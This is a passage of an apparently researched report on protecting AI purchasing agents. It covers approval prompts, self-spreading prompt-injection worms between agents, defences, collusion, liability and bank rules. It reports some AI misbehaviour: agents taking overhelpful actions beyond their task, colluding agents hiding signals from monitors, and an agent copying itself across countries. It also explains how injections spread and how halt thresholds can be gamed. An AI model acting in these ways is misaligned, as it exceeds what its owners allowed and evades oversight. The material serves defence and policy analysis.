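An owner could also start with strict limits and relax them as an agent proves reliable, which Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority. An agent that has earned little trust would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, a trusted agent could hold standing permissions. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it would get access only for the duration of a task and might also need a person's approval. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, the system would cancel its permissions and any it had passed on.

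This is a proposed framework without experiments. The limits would have to rise slowly. After 100 purchases without a serious error, an owner can be 95% confident that the agent makes one in no more than about 3% of similar purchases. The average loss per purchase could then be up to $1.50 with a $50 limit, or up to $90 with a $3,000 limit. Keeping the average to $1.50 at the higher limit would require a record of about 6,000 purchases without a serious error.

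An agent's clean record with honest sellers doesn't show how it would respond to a skilled attacker, and the record goes out of date when the agent switches to a new model. If an agent's authority to spend depends on public ratings, fake ratings could raise the amount it may spend, and false complaints could shut down a competitor's agent. An owner would do better to rely mainly on the agent's record of working for them, and to keep a firm spending limit even after a long run of successes.

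### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

An agent's permissions can change while it is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company cut its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, and after it closed the deal, the company's only recourse was the marketplace's dispute process. In an attack, an agent could keep spending under its old authority even after its owner noticed something wrong and cut the limit to zero.

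Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a hand-over. Where the check takes place also matters, because an agent that checks its limit at 2:00 and pays at 2:05 will miss a change made at 2:03. The payment service can avoid this by looking up the current limit as part of the payment. For a contract without an immediate payment, the seller needs a way to confirm that the buyer's agent still has the authority it had when talks began.

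Two further measures would help if the limit itself were wrong. Both agents could state the terms in a structured form before committing, so that the owner could review them, and a cooling-off period could give the owner time to cancel. The owner would wait longer for the cups, though, and cancelling could not take back data that the agent had already sent.

### How carefully people approve

Many systems ask a person to approve risky actions. This would be a strong defence if people examined each request. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe.

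To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated alternative. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

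The automated check, which uses a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had blocked. Also requiring a tester's approval would therefore have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. In a separate test, Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research had designed, even after improvements, so it can't replace a firm limit on what the agent can reach.

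People may also approve a harmful action because the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing about the earlier copying.

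The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
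| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to help, but the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points with a 95% interval that included zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare and nobody has asked them to concentrate on approvals for 20 minutes.

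Letting people set rules in advance could reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. People who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. People who first set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer.

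In Yan's study, the main problem was how participants responded to prompts, not the rules themselves. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. For example, they approved a $25 airport lounge pass 61% of the time, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve every action. The study used a simulation with no real money, and the excessive actions were overhelpful, not malicious. It still suggests that owners who want a rule to protect them should choose "never" for some actions in advance.

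Frequent permission prompts lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They might have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently reading them. The café owner could approve the seller, the price and the delivery date in one prompt and skip the prompts for opening web pages. Reid and colleagues also suggest occasionally inserting known bad requests to test whether reviewers still catch them.

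### What each limit costs

Discretion makes an agent useful, and each limit removes some of that discretion. An agent that can pay only existing suppliers can't switch to a cheaper new one, and an agent that must follow a fixed plan can't take advantage of an unexpected offer. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends judging a limit by false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents.

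Users may loosen or switch off limits that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, another kind of limit, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

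The value of a limit also depends on which other limits are in place. Suppose each completed task saves the café $10. If CaMeL causes 13.4 more tasks in every 100 to fail, it costs the café an average of $1.34 per task. When a successful attack would cost $3,000, CaMeL pays for itself if it prevents at least one attack in about every 2,200 tasks. If a spending limit caps the loss at $200, CaMeL would have to prevent one in about every 150 tasks. A spending limit therefore makes CaMeL less valuable for protecting money, but not for protecting private data, where a successful attack could cost far more than $200.

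Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for actions that are hard to reverse. The café's agent can therefore search for suppliers, compare them and draft messages quite freely, but it needs firm limits on making payments, entering commitments and releasing private data. The owner still gets most of the benefit of the agent's discretion, because finding a good supplier takes far more decisions than paying one.

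## Stopping attacks that spread between agents

A spending limit protects the café owner's money, but it doesn't protect the bakery next door. If a hostile message persuades the café's agent to forward it to every business the café deals with, the café may lose nothing and its owner may never notice. The bakery's agent then receives the message from a customer it has served for months.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Between agents, a worm can be a prompt injection in ordinary language that gets each agent that reads it to pass it on. Defending each agent separately is not enough, partly because owners have little reason to pay to prevent harm to others. Separate defences can also miss a coordinated attack, which Schroeder de Witt points out can look harmless to an overseer who examines each agent's part by itself.

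### Three routes between agents

Reid and colleagues describe three routes by which malicious or mistaken content can reach agents that have no direct relationship.

The first is shared tools and data. In their hypothetical example, an attacker alters a tool on a popular server. The tool still returns correct data, but its answers now contain instructions. Some agents obey the instructions, while others pass them on when they summarise the answer for a colleague or business partner. Within hours the attack is running at dozens of organisations that have never done business with one another. An organisation that vets its own agents rigorously can still fall victim, because it doesn't control the tool.

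Attacks can also spread through messages, most easily between agents that trust each other. If the bakery's agent assumes that requests from the café's agent are legitimate, an attacker needs to deceive only the café's agent.

Agents can also influence one another through public signals such as prices and ratings. A small price cut might lead thousands of shopping agents to switch to the same supplier at once. The supplier might then raise its price, causing them all to leave. An attacker could start this by faking the first signal, without sending any agent an instruction, so a filter for prompt injections would not detect the attack. Reid and colleagues compare the danger to the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading contributed to a fall that briefly erased about $1 trillion from US share values.

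### The AgentWorm tests

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw and tested it in an isolated network. Several agents ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw, each with its own files, and could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected one agent and then let the agents interact by themselves. They counted an attack as successful only if it was saved in the next agent's configuration, took effect after a restart, and got that agent to pass it on during routine conversation.

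In 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks that arrived through a skill succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Among 90 chains of infection tracked for up to five steps, those that used skills averaged 4.8 steps. Those that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because each model reworded the message a little, which gradually weakened it.

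An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, so the weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw. However, none of the five models was a leading commercial model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, the best of which resist prompt injection much better. Zhang and colleagues also expect the attack to spread more slowly in real use, where other conversation dilutes it and people may notice strange requests.

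They then tried several defences with four of the models:

| Defence | Attacks that fully succeeded | Agents that still passed the attack on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% |
| Written advice to be careful | 55% | Not reported |
| The same, plus a rule to treat outside content as data | 53% | Not reported |
| The same, plus a rule against changing its own configuration | 37% | Not reported |
| Restrictions on the commands the agent can run | 0% | 70% |
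| Sandbox | 0% | 0% |

The command restrictions show most clearly why an owner's safety is a poor measure of a defence. They stopped all the harmful commands, so the owner was safe, but most agents still infected others, making them what Zhang and colleagues call "asymptomatic carriers".

The sandbox worked because it discarded any change to the agent's configuration at the end of the session. This guarantees protection against attacks that need such a change, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an injection that an agent reads and forwards within one session. OpenClaw comes with a sandbox, but Zhang and colleagues found it switched on in none of the 82 readable configuration files they collected from GitHub. People who publish these files may not be typical, and only 14 of the files came from active deployments.

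### Evidence from outside tests

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious attack that spread itself between agents outside tests and demonstrations. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks since at least 2024, when *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented the first worm aimed at applications built on generative AI.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-copying injections in June while using its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. In the simplest case, an agent that was answering an email copied the injection into its reply. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign of these injections outside its training environments. It now trains future models against them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that outside commentators want businesses to limit which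 agents have tools for writing.

A demonstration in Microsoft's Copilot for Word came closer to ordinary use. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how the data scientist Håkon Måløy got Copilot to halve the financial figures in a report and copy hidden instructions into the new document. That document could infect others, even after someone deleted the original. Microsoft tried two fixes, but a reworded attack got past the first and Måløy defeated the second within a day.

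OpenAI can report only what it sees. An outbreak among self-hosted agents could go unrecognised for longer, because no company can watch them all.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose each infected agent reaches 20 others and infects 10% of them. Each infection then causes 20 × 0.10 = 2 more, so the number of new infections doubles each round. Starting from one infected agent, the tenth round alone adds 1,024.

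If a share *p* of all agents is fully protected and contacts are random, the same share of each infected agent's contacts comes to nothing. Each infection then causes 2 × (1 − *p*) more. This falls below one, and the outbreak shrinks, once more than half of the agents are protected:

| Agents fully protected | New infections caused by each one | New infections in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1,024 |
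| 25% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.001 |

If 60% of agents are protected, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about five on average, including the first. The other 40% also benefit, without adopting the protection themselves.

Partial protection may not stop an attack from spreading, even if every agent has it. The most effective written rules in the AgentWorm tests cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. If every agent in this example had equally effective rules, each infection would still cause about 1.1 new infections. Better models could help far more. At the 0.2% success rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5, an infected agent would have to reach 500 others to cause one new infection on average.

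Zhang and colleagues made a similar projection, assuming that each agent meets five others per round. With Kimi K2.5, the most resistant model they tested, each infected agent infects 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per round. They calculated that if owners cleaned half of all infected agents every round, 37% to 58% of agents would still be infected at any time, depending on the model, because cleaned agents can catch the attack again. They conclude that clean-up alone can't prevent a large outbreak, but under their own equations it could if owners cleaned more than two thirds of infected agents each round with Kimi, or about 81% with MiniMax.

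Both models assume that agents contact each other at random, which is unrealistic when many of them use the same tool. In a population of 10,000 agents, 60% of them fully protected, an outbreak that spreads through messages would usually stop after about five infections. But if an attacker takes control of a currency converter that 4,000 of the agents use, the attack reaches about 1,600 unprotected agents, and at the same 10% rate, 160 of them accept it almost at once. If each starts a chain that averages five infections, the total approaches 800.

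Securing the converter would prevent all 160 of those first infections, while protecting 160 more agents, chosen at random from the unprotected ones, would prevent about six. This suggests that tool signing and quick delisting matter most for the tools with the most users.

### Who can run each defence

Several measures could lower the number of contacts, the share of agents that accept an attack, or the time an infection lasts. Different parties would have to run them, and each sees only part of what is happening:

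| Measure | Who would run it | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity checks on memory and configuration | The agent's owner or hosting company | That agent's files |
| Quarantine of incoming messages | The agent's owner or hosting company | What reaches that agent |
| Rate limits | Messaging services, hosting companies and tool operators | How often agents use their service |
| Diversity of models | Each owner, by choosing a model | Their own choice, but seldom other people's |
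| Monitoring of who influences whom | Marketplaces and messaging services | Traffic on their own platform |
| Shared warnings | Affected organisations and someone to collect their reports | What members report |
| Automatic halts | Marketplaces, registries and payment services | Activity on their own systems |

### Checking files and incoming messages

An integrity check extends version pinning to the agent's own memory and configuration files, so the agent's software won't load a changed file until the owner approves it. The version of OpenClaw in the AgentWorm tests loaded its configuration without this check. Once the attack was in the configuration, no agent removed it, and it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested for this.

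Configuration files rarely change, so the café owner could review each change, but memory changes with almost every task, so a fingerprint would raise constant alarms. It's more practical to record where each memory came from, as Reid and colleagues recommend for files that agents share. The software could then avoid treating a note from a seller's page as an instruction from the owner. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spread between different agent frameworks through saved files. It argues that teaching models to prioritise their owners' instructions doesn't directly address an attack that an agent saves and reads again later.

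Quarantine software holds each incoming message before the agent acts on it, removes anything that looks like an instruction, and passes on the rest as data. Reid and colleagues recommend treating answers from remote tools the same way and keeping logs that investigators can use to trace an attack. Messages from familiar agents need quarantine too, because the attacker relies on infected partners. The café could also hold unexpected files for an hour, which would allow time for a warning to arrive and would hardly matter for a delivery of cups later in the month.

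### Rate limits and a mixture of models

A messaging service could limit each agent to eight new contacts a day. If owners clean infected agents within a day, each infection in the earlier example would cause 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 more, and the outbreak would shrink. If cleaning takes three days, each infected agent would reach 24 others and cause 2.4 more infections, and the outbreak would grow. The limit therefore mainly gives owners more time to clean infected agents. The service can count an agent's contacts without reading its messages. It would have to set a higher limit for replies, because a busy seller may answer hundreds of buyers a day.

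Defences also need to limit repeated attempts on the same agent. With Kimi K2.5, AgentWorm succeeded on the first attempt 22% of the time and within three attempts 40% of the time.

Using different models should slow an attack that works on only some of them. If half of the agents in the example ran a model that always rejected the attack, each infection would cause only one more. But real models share more weaknesses than this example assumes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of over 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the AgentWorm tests, attacks through skills succeeded at least 87% of the time with four of the five models, including one from a developer with separate safety training.

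Even without an attacker, a mistake spread through a mixed group in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues conclude that a mixture of models can weaken this kind of spread without preventing it.

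An attack can also adapt to each target. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested malware that uses an AI agent to plan a different attack on each computer. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), it spread to an average of 20.4 machines during week-long runs on an isolated network of 33. The network's mix of Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices did not stop the worm from spreading, though all of them had known weaknesses.

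In an open ecosystem, nobody can see how many agents run the same model. An owner who chose an uncommon model for diversity might end up with one that is more vulnerable to attacks, which would make matters worse for everyone. The café owner should choose a model that resists injection well and use a different one to check unusual requests.

### Monitoring who influences whom

A marketplace can record which agents contact one another and whose behaviour changes afterwards. If 50 agents begin sending similar messages soon after each has heard from an infected one, the marketplace may be able to use the record to trace the attack to its source. The record also shows which agents and tools have the most influence, and therefore which to secure first.

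Nobody has this view of an open ecosystem because, as Reid and colleagues note, no platform sits between all the participants. An outbreak could stay below every platform's alarm threshold. For example, if five platforms each have a threshold of 100 copies of a message and each see 30, none raises an alarm, even though there are 150 copies in total.

Pooling the records would solve that problem but create a serious privacy risk, because the records would reveal which suppliers the café uses, how often it negotiates and perhaps when it is short of money. The platforms could instead share only how many times they have seen a message with a particular fingerprint. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods, could add up these counts without revealing each platform's figure. Schroeder de Witt cautions that researchers don't yet know how much such methods would reduce privacy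 and performance when agents interact freely in natural language.

Fingerprints also fail when agents reword a message, as agents did in the AgentWorm tests. Matching by meaning would catch more of these messages but require the platforms to examine more private content. Reid and colleagues suggest detecting outbreaks statistically from partial data, or combining results from organisations that volunteer to take part. They say these methods are at an early stage.

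### Warning other agents

An organisation that discovers an attack can help others by quickly sharing the affected tool's version, the signs of infection and advice on what to suspend. In the unprotected example, about 63 agents are infected after five rounds and 2,047 after ten. If a round lasts an hour, a warning that arrives after ten hours instead of five leaves more than 30 times as many infected agents to clean.

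Reid and colleagues recommend requiring members of a marketplace to report incidents to one another, and having organisations in open environments agree to share warnings voluntarily. Someone still has to check the reports, because an attacker could issue a false warning about a competitor's tool or hide a prompt injection in a warning. As with a withdrawn skill, the café's agent could suspend the tool and ask its owner, but it shouldn't follow any other instruction in the warning, even if the warning is signed.

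### Collusion that looks like trade

Malicious agents can cooperate without infecting other agents. Suppose a buyer gets two quotes for cups worth $2,000, one for $2,900 and another for $3,400. The buyer can't tell from the quotes alone whether the second seller is simply expensive or the two sellers have agreed to make the first quote look cheap.

Reid and colleagues distinguish between open discussion of a plan, tacit collusion in which agents adapt to one another's prices, and hidden signals in wording, bids or timing. They cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit means of communicating. But prices that rise together don't prove collusion, since an increase in the price of paper would raise costs for every honest cup seller.

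The seller's operator could check its agent's messages and reasoning for collusion, but the operator profits from the higher price. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to require this monitoring and to look for suspicious patterns across sellers. They also warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor detects, because this could encourage them to hide their coordination better.

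A malicious operator would probably not report anything. In an open market, the café owner could ask for sealed quotes in a fixed format, which leaves less room for hidden signals, and invite a seller from outside the usual group. These steps would help less if one party controlled all the supposed competitors (a Sybil attack).

### Halting an outbreak across platforms

Stock exchanges automatically pause trading when prices move too sharply. Reid and colleagues propose similar multi-level "circuit breakers" for agents. A messaging service could first slow the agents' messages, then block a suspicious type of message, and pause all traffic only if the outbreak kept growing. A mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction would give people more time to react.

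The thresholds that trigger a halt are hard to choose. Attackers who know them can stay just below them, or deliberately trigger a halt on a competitor's busiest day. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the triggers for some circuit breakers secret to stop agents from gaming them. A false alarm would also do less damage if the halt covered only one tool or one kind of message.

No single operator can halt an attack that moves between platforms. According to Reid and colleagues, the necessary parts exist separately: financial circuit breakers, registries that can restore earlier versions, and computer emergency teams that coordinate responses. But the operators have no forum for acting together, and it's unclear what legal protection they would have for interrupting an attack. Attacks that cross national borders are even harder to stop. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate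 themselves* describes a test by Palisade Research in which an agent copied itself to computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

Reid and colleagues see this as a collective action problem, which would need a standards body or another convener to bring the operators together. The operators could agree in advance who may call for a halt, on what evidence and for how long. For instance, one registry might be able to suspend a tool everywhere, but the suspension would lapse after two hours unless a second operator confirmed the danger.

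Such an agreement wouldn't need to include everyone. If the participating services carried 12 of each agent's 20 contacts, a halt would leave eight, and each infection would cause an average of only 0.8 new ones. Self-hosted agents could ignore the halt but would lose access to those services while it lasted. Owners would have to clean their agents during the halt, because an attack left in an agent's files could start spreading again as soon as the services reopened.

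## Legal duties and incentives to adopt defences

A messaging service that pauses its traffic to stop an outbreak loses business, while much of the benefit goes to agents on other services. Many defences have the same problem, because the party best placed to prevent a harm often isn't the one that suffers it.

Suppose a registry receives 1,000 new skills a month, three of them malicious. Careful review costs $50 per skill and catches all three. Each malicious skill that got through would cost users and third parties $40,000, but the registry only $1,000 in lost business.

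| | Registry | Users and third parties | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Harm prevented | $3,000 | $120,000 | $123,000 |
| Net gain from reviewing | −$47,000 | $120,000 | $73,000 |

Reviewing is worthwhile overall, but the registry loses $47,000 a month by doing it. Users might pay for better reviews if they could recognise them, but a café owner can't easily tell a careful review from a careless one. The registry would have a financial reason to review if the law made it pay for at least $47,000 of the $120,000 in harm to others, or about 39%.

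If a registry had to pay for all harm caused by the skills it lists, its cheapest option might be to list only skills from large companies and reject the honest but unknown developers who write most of the others. A negligence rule, under which the registry pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, avoids much of this problem. But someone then has to decide which precautions are reasonable, which is difficult when scanners disagree as much as ClawHub's do.

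### Who pays for the harm

In traditional agency law, an agent is a person. A principal is bound by what the agent does with actual or apparent authority. Apparent authority is authority that the principal's own conduct led the other side to assume. Software isn't a legal person, so courts can't apply these rules to it directly, but they can treat its acts as those of whoever deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong advice its chatbot gave about a refund. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

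Liability of this kind gives principals a reason to take precautions. A café owner who must honour whatever the purchasing agent agrees to will probably set a spending limit. In the Davos case, the result might depend on whether the entrepreneur had given the organisers reason to believe the agent could make commitments.

The argument is weaker when an attacker has hijacked the agent. The café owner may not have been careless, and the model's developer or the website that hosted the injection may have been better able to prevent the loss. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill on consumers' agents, doesn't settle who should pay in such cases.

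Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive that counts software as a product. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, such as a café owner losing $3,000. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and many skills fit that description.

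Insurance could also encourage precautions, since insurers can charge less to customers who take them. But for small businesses the sums are tiny. If one café in 1,000 loses $3,000 each year, the expected loss is $3 per café. A precaution that capped the loss at $200 would save the insurer $2.80 per café each year, which is too little to pay for an inspection or to interest the owner in a discount. Insurance is more promising for registries and agent providers, which could face much larger claims.

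Insurers also must plan for many claims at once. With 10,000 insured cafés and independent losses, the insurer in this example would expect about ten claims a year, or $30,000. If the risk came instead from one tool that every café used, it might pay nothing for centuries and then $30 million in one year. The average yearly cost would be the same, but the insurer would need far more capital. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026, so a business's ordinary policy may not cover harm caused by its agent.

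### The EU AI Act and other regulation

Regulation can require precautions before anyone brings a legal claim. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example, but it predates the widespread use of agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that the Act covers agents in principle but is poorly suited to them.

The Act assigns duties by role. In the cup purchase, the company that sells the shopping agent is a provider and the café is a deployer. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties.

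The strictest rules for providers and deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components and systems used in education or the courts. An agent that buys cups isn't one of these. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose agent would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough. Even experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of the 106 uses of AI in a study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues.

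Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable misuse and make the systems resistant to outsiders who try to change their behaviour. This should cover many prompt injections. However, the Act's list of attacks focuses on tampering with data, models and inputs, and barely covers harmful plans made up of innocent-looking steps. Deployers mainly have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find this worrying because deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, and so may have the most control over it.

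The high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. The main dates are now:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including harmful manipulation and deception |
| August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
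| 2 August 2026 | The EU AI Office's power to enforce those duties, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The disclosure duty offers limited protection against fraud. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* describes the duty as covering systems that interact directly with individuals, so it may not apply when a seller's agent talks only to the café's agent. The law firm Jones Walker points out in *Label Me This* (2026) that the people most responsible for fraud and impersonation are the least likely to label their content.

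Model developers' duties are currently more useful. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must protect those models from theft and assess whether they could enable cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, among other dangers. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta. The code lists agent identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring as possible safeguards but requires none of them.

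The largest gap for open ecosystems concerns tools. Their makers are often neither model developers nor system providers, so most of the Act doesn't apply to them. The Act relies instead on contracts between toolmakers and providers of high-risk systems. Its main duties would therefore not apply to a stranger who publishes a quote-comparison skill, and probably not to the registry that lists it.

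Enforcement has started on a small scale. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about how developers secure and monitor their models. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the AI Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. Victims can't make up for weak enforcement by suing under the Act, although other EU laws may give them a right to sue.

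Companies have also had little official advice on agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about them by early 2026. The paper identifies eight other sets of EU rules that a provider may have to consider.

Other jurisdictions rely more on general law or voluntary guidance. California and New York regulate large developers of advanced AI, whatever their models are for. This avoids the classification problem but misses capable agents from smaller companies. In the UK, a business that misleads customers through an agent is subject to the same consumer law as one that misleads them through its staff. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations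 limit what agents can reach and keep people accountable for them.

### Banks that shut agents out

A platform doesn't need to wait for agent-specific laws, because it can simply refuse to deal with agents. Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026, and the following month several large US financial companies restricted agents that log in with a customer's password:

| Company | Policy | What customers can still do |
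|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents inside accounts | Share read-only data through approved services |
| Citigroup | No logins or transactions by outside agents | Share limited read-only data through certain services |
| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits while it works out who is liable | Approve payments themselves |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Use read-only connections once Schwab has built them |
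| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's own risk | Use an agent and bear any losses |

Most of these details come from The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* describes Bank of America's policy, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describes Morgan Stanley's. RBC, BMO and TD had adopted similar blocks in Canada by 28 October, according to The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

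The banks have a strong security argument. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. The bank can't apply a lower spending limit to the agent or tell afterwards whether the customer or the agent made a payment. If a prompt injection redirects the agent, the bank sees an ordinary login.

Banks also have a financial motive to keep agents out. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Apollo's chief economist warned that agents could automatically move such money to accounts that pay more. Paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The banks' security concerns may still be sincere, but they would have this motive even if agents were safe.

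There is little evidence of harm so far. Some agents reportedly attempted actions beyond their instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Schwab blocks only 10 to 20 attempts a week. Still, banks don't have to wait for losses before taking preventive measures, and passwords are an unnecessarily dangerous way to give an agent access.

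Limiting agents to read-only access can leave legitimate users substantially worse off. A household that keeps $10,000 in a current account at 0.1% would earn $320 a year more at 3.3%. An agent can recommend moving the money, but the household has to do it, and many never will. The café's agent could match invoices to bank payments, but the owner would have to make each payment by hand.

Wells Fargo lets customers use agents but makes them bear the risk. Its terms treat every transaction an agent makes as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Such terms encourage customers to choose their agents carefully, but they reduce the bank's incentive to look for signs that an agent has been hijacked, which it may be able to spot before the customer does.

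It is uncertain whether such terms would hold up. US law generally limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, but this protection doesn't usually cover transfers made by someone the consumer gave the login to, at least until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing them. It is unclear how this exception applies to software. The protection covers only consumer accounts, so it wouldn't cover a café's business account. According to The Paypers, regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

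### A right to delegate

Amazon tried to enforce a similar exclusion in court. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. A judge barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban in August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that the court thought Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon, so the company had probably not broken federal hacking law. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

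The ruling doesn't give users a general right to send agents. It concerned a temporary order, and Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* notes that the case continues in the lower court. Amazon can still try to block agents by technical means, as it does with Muse.

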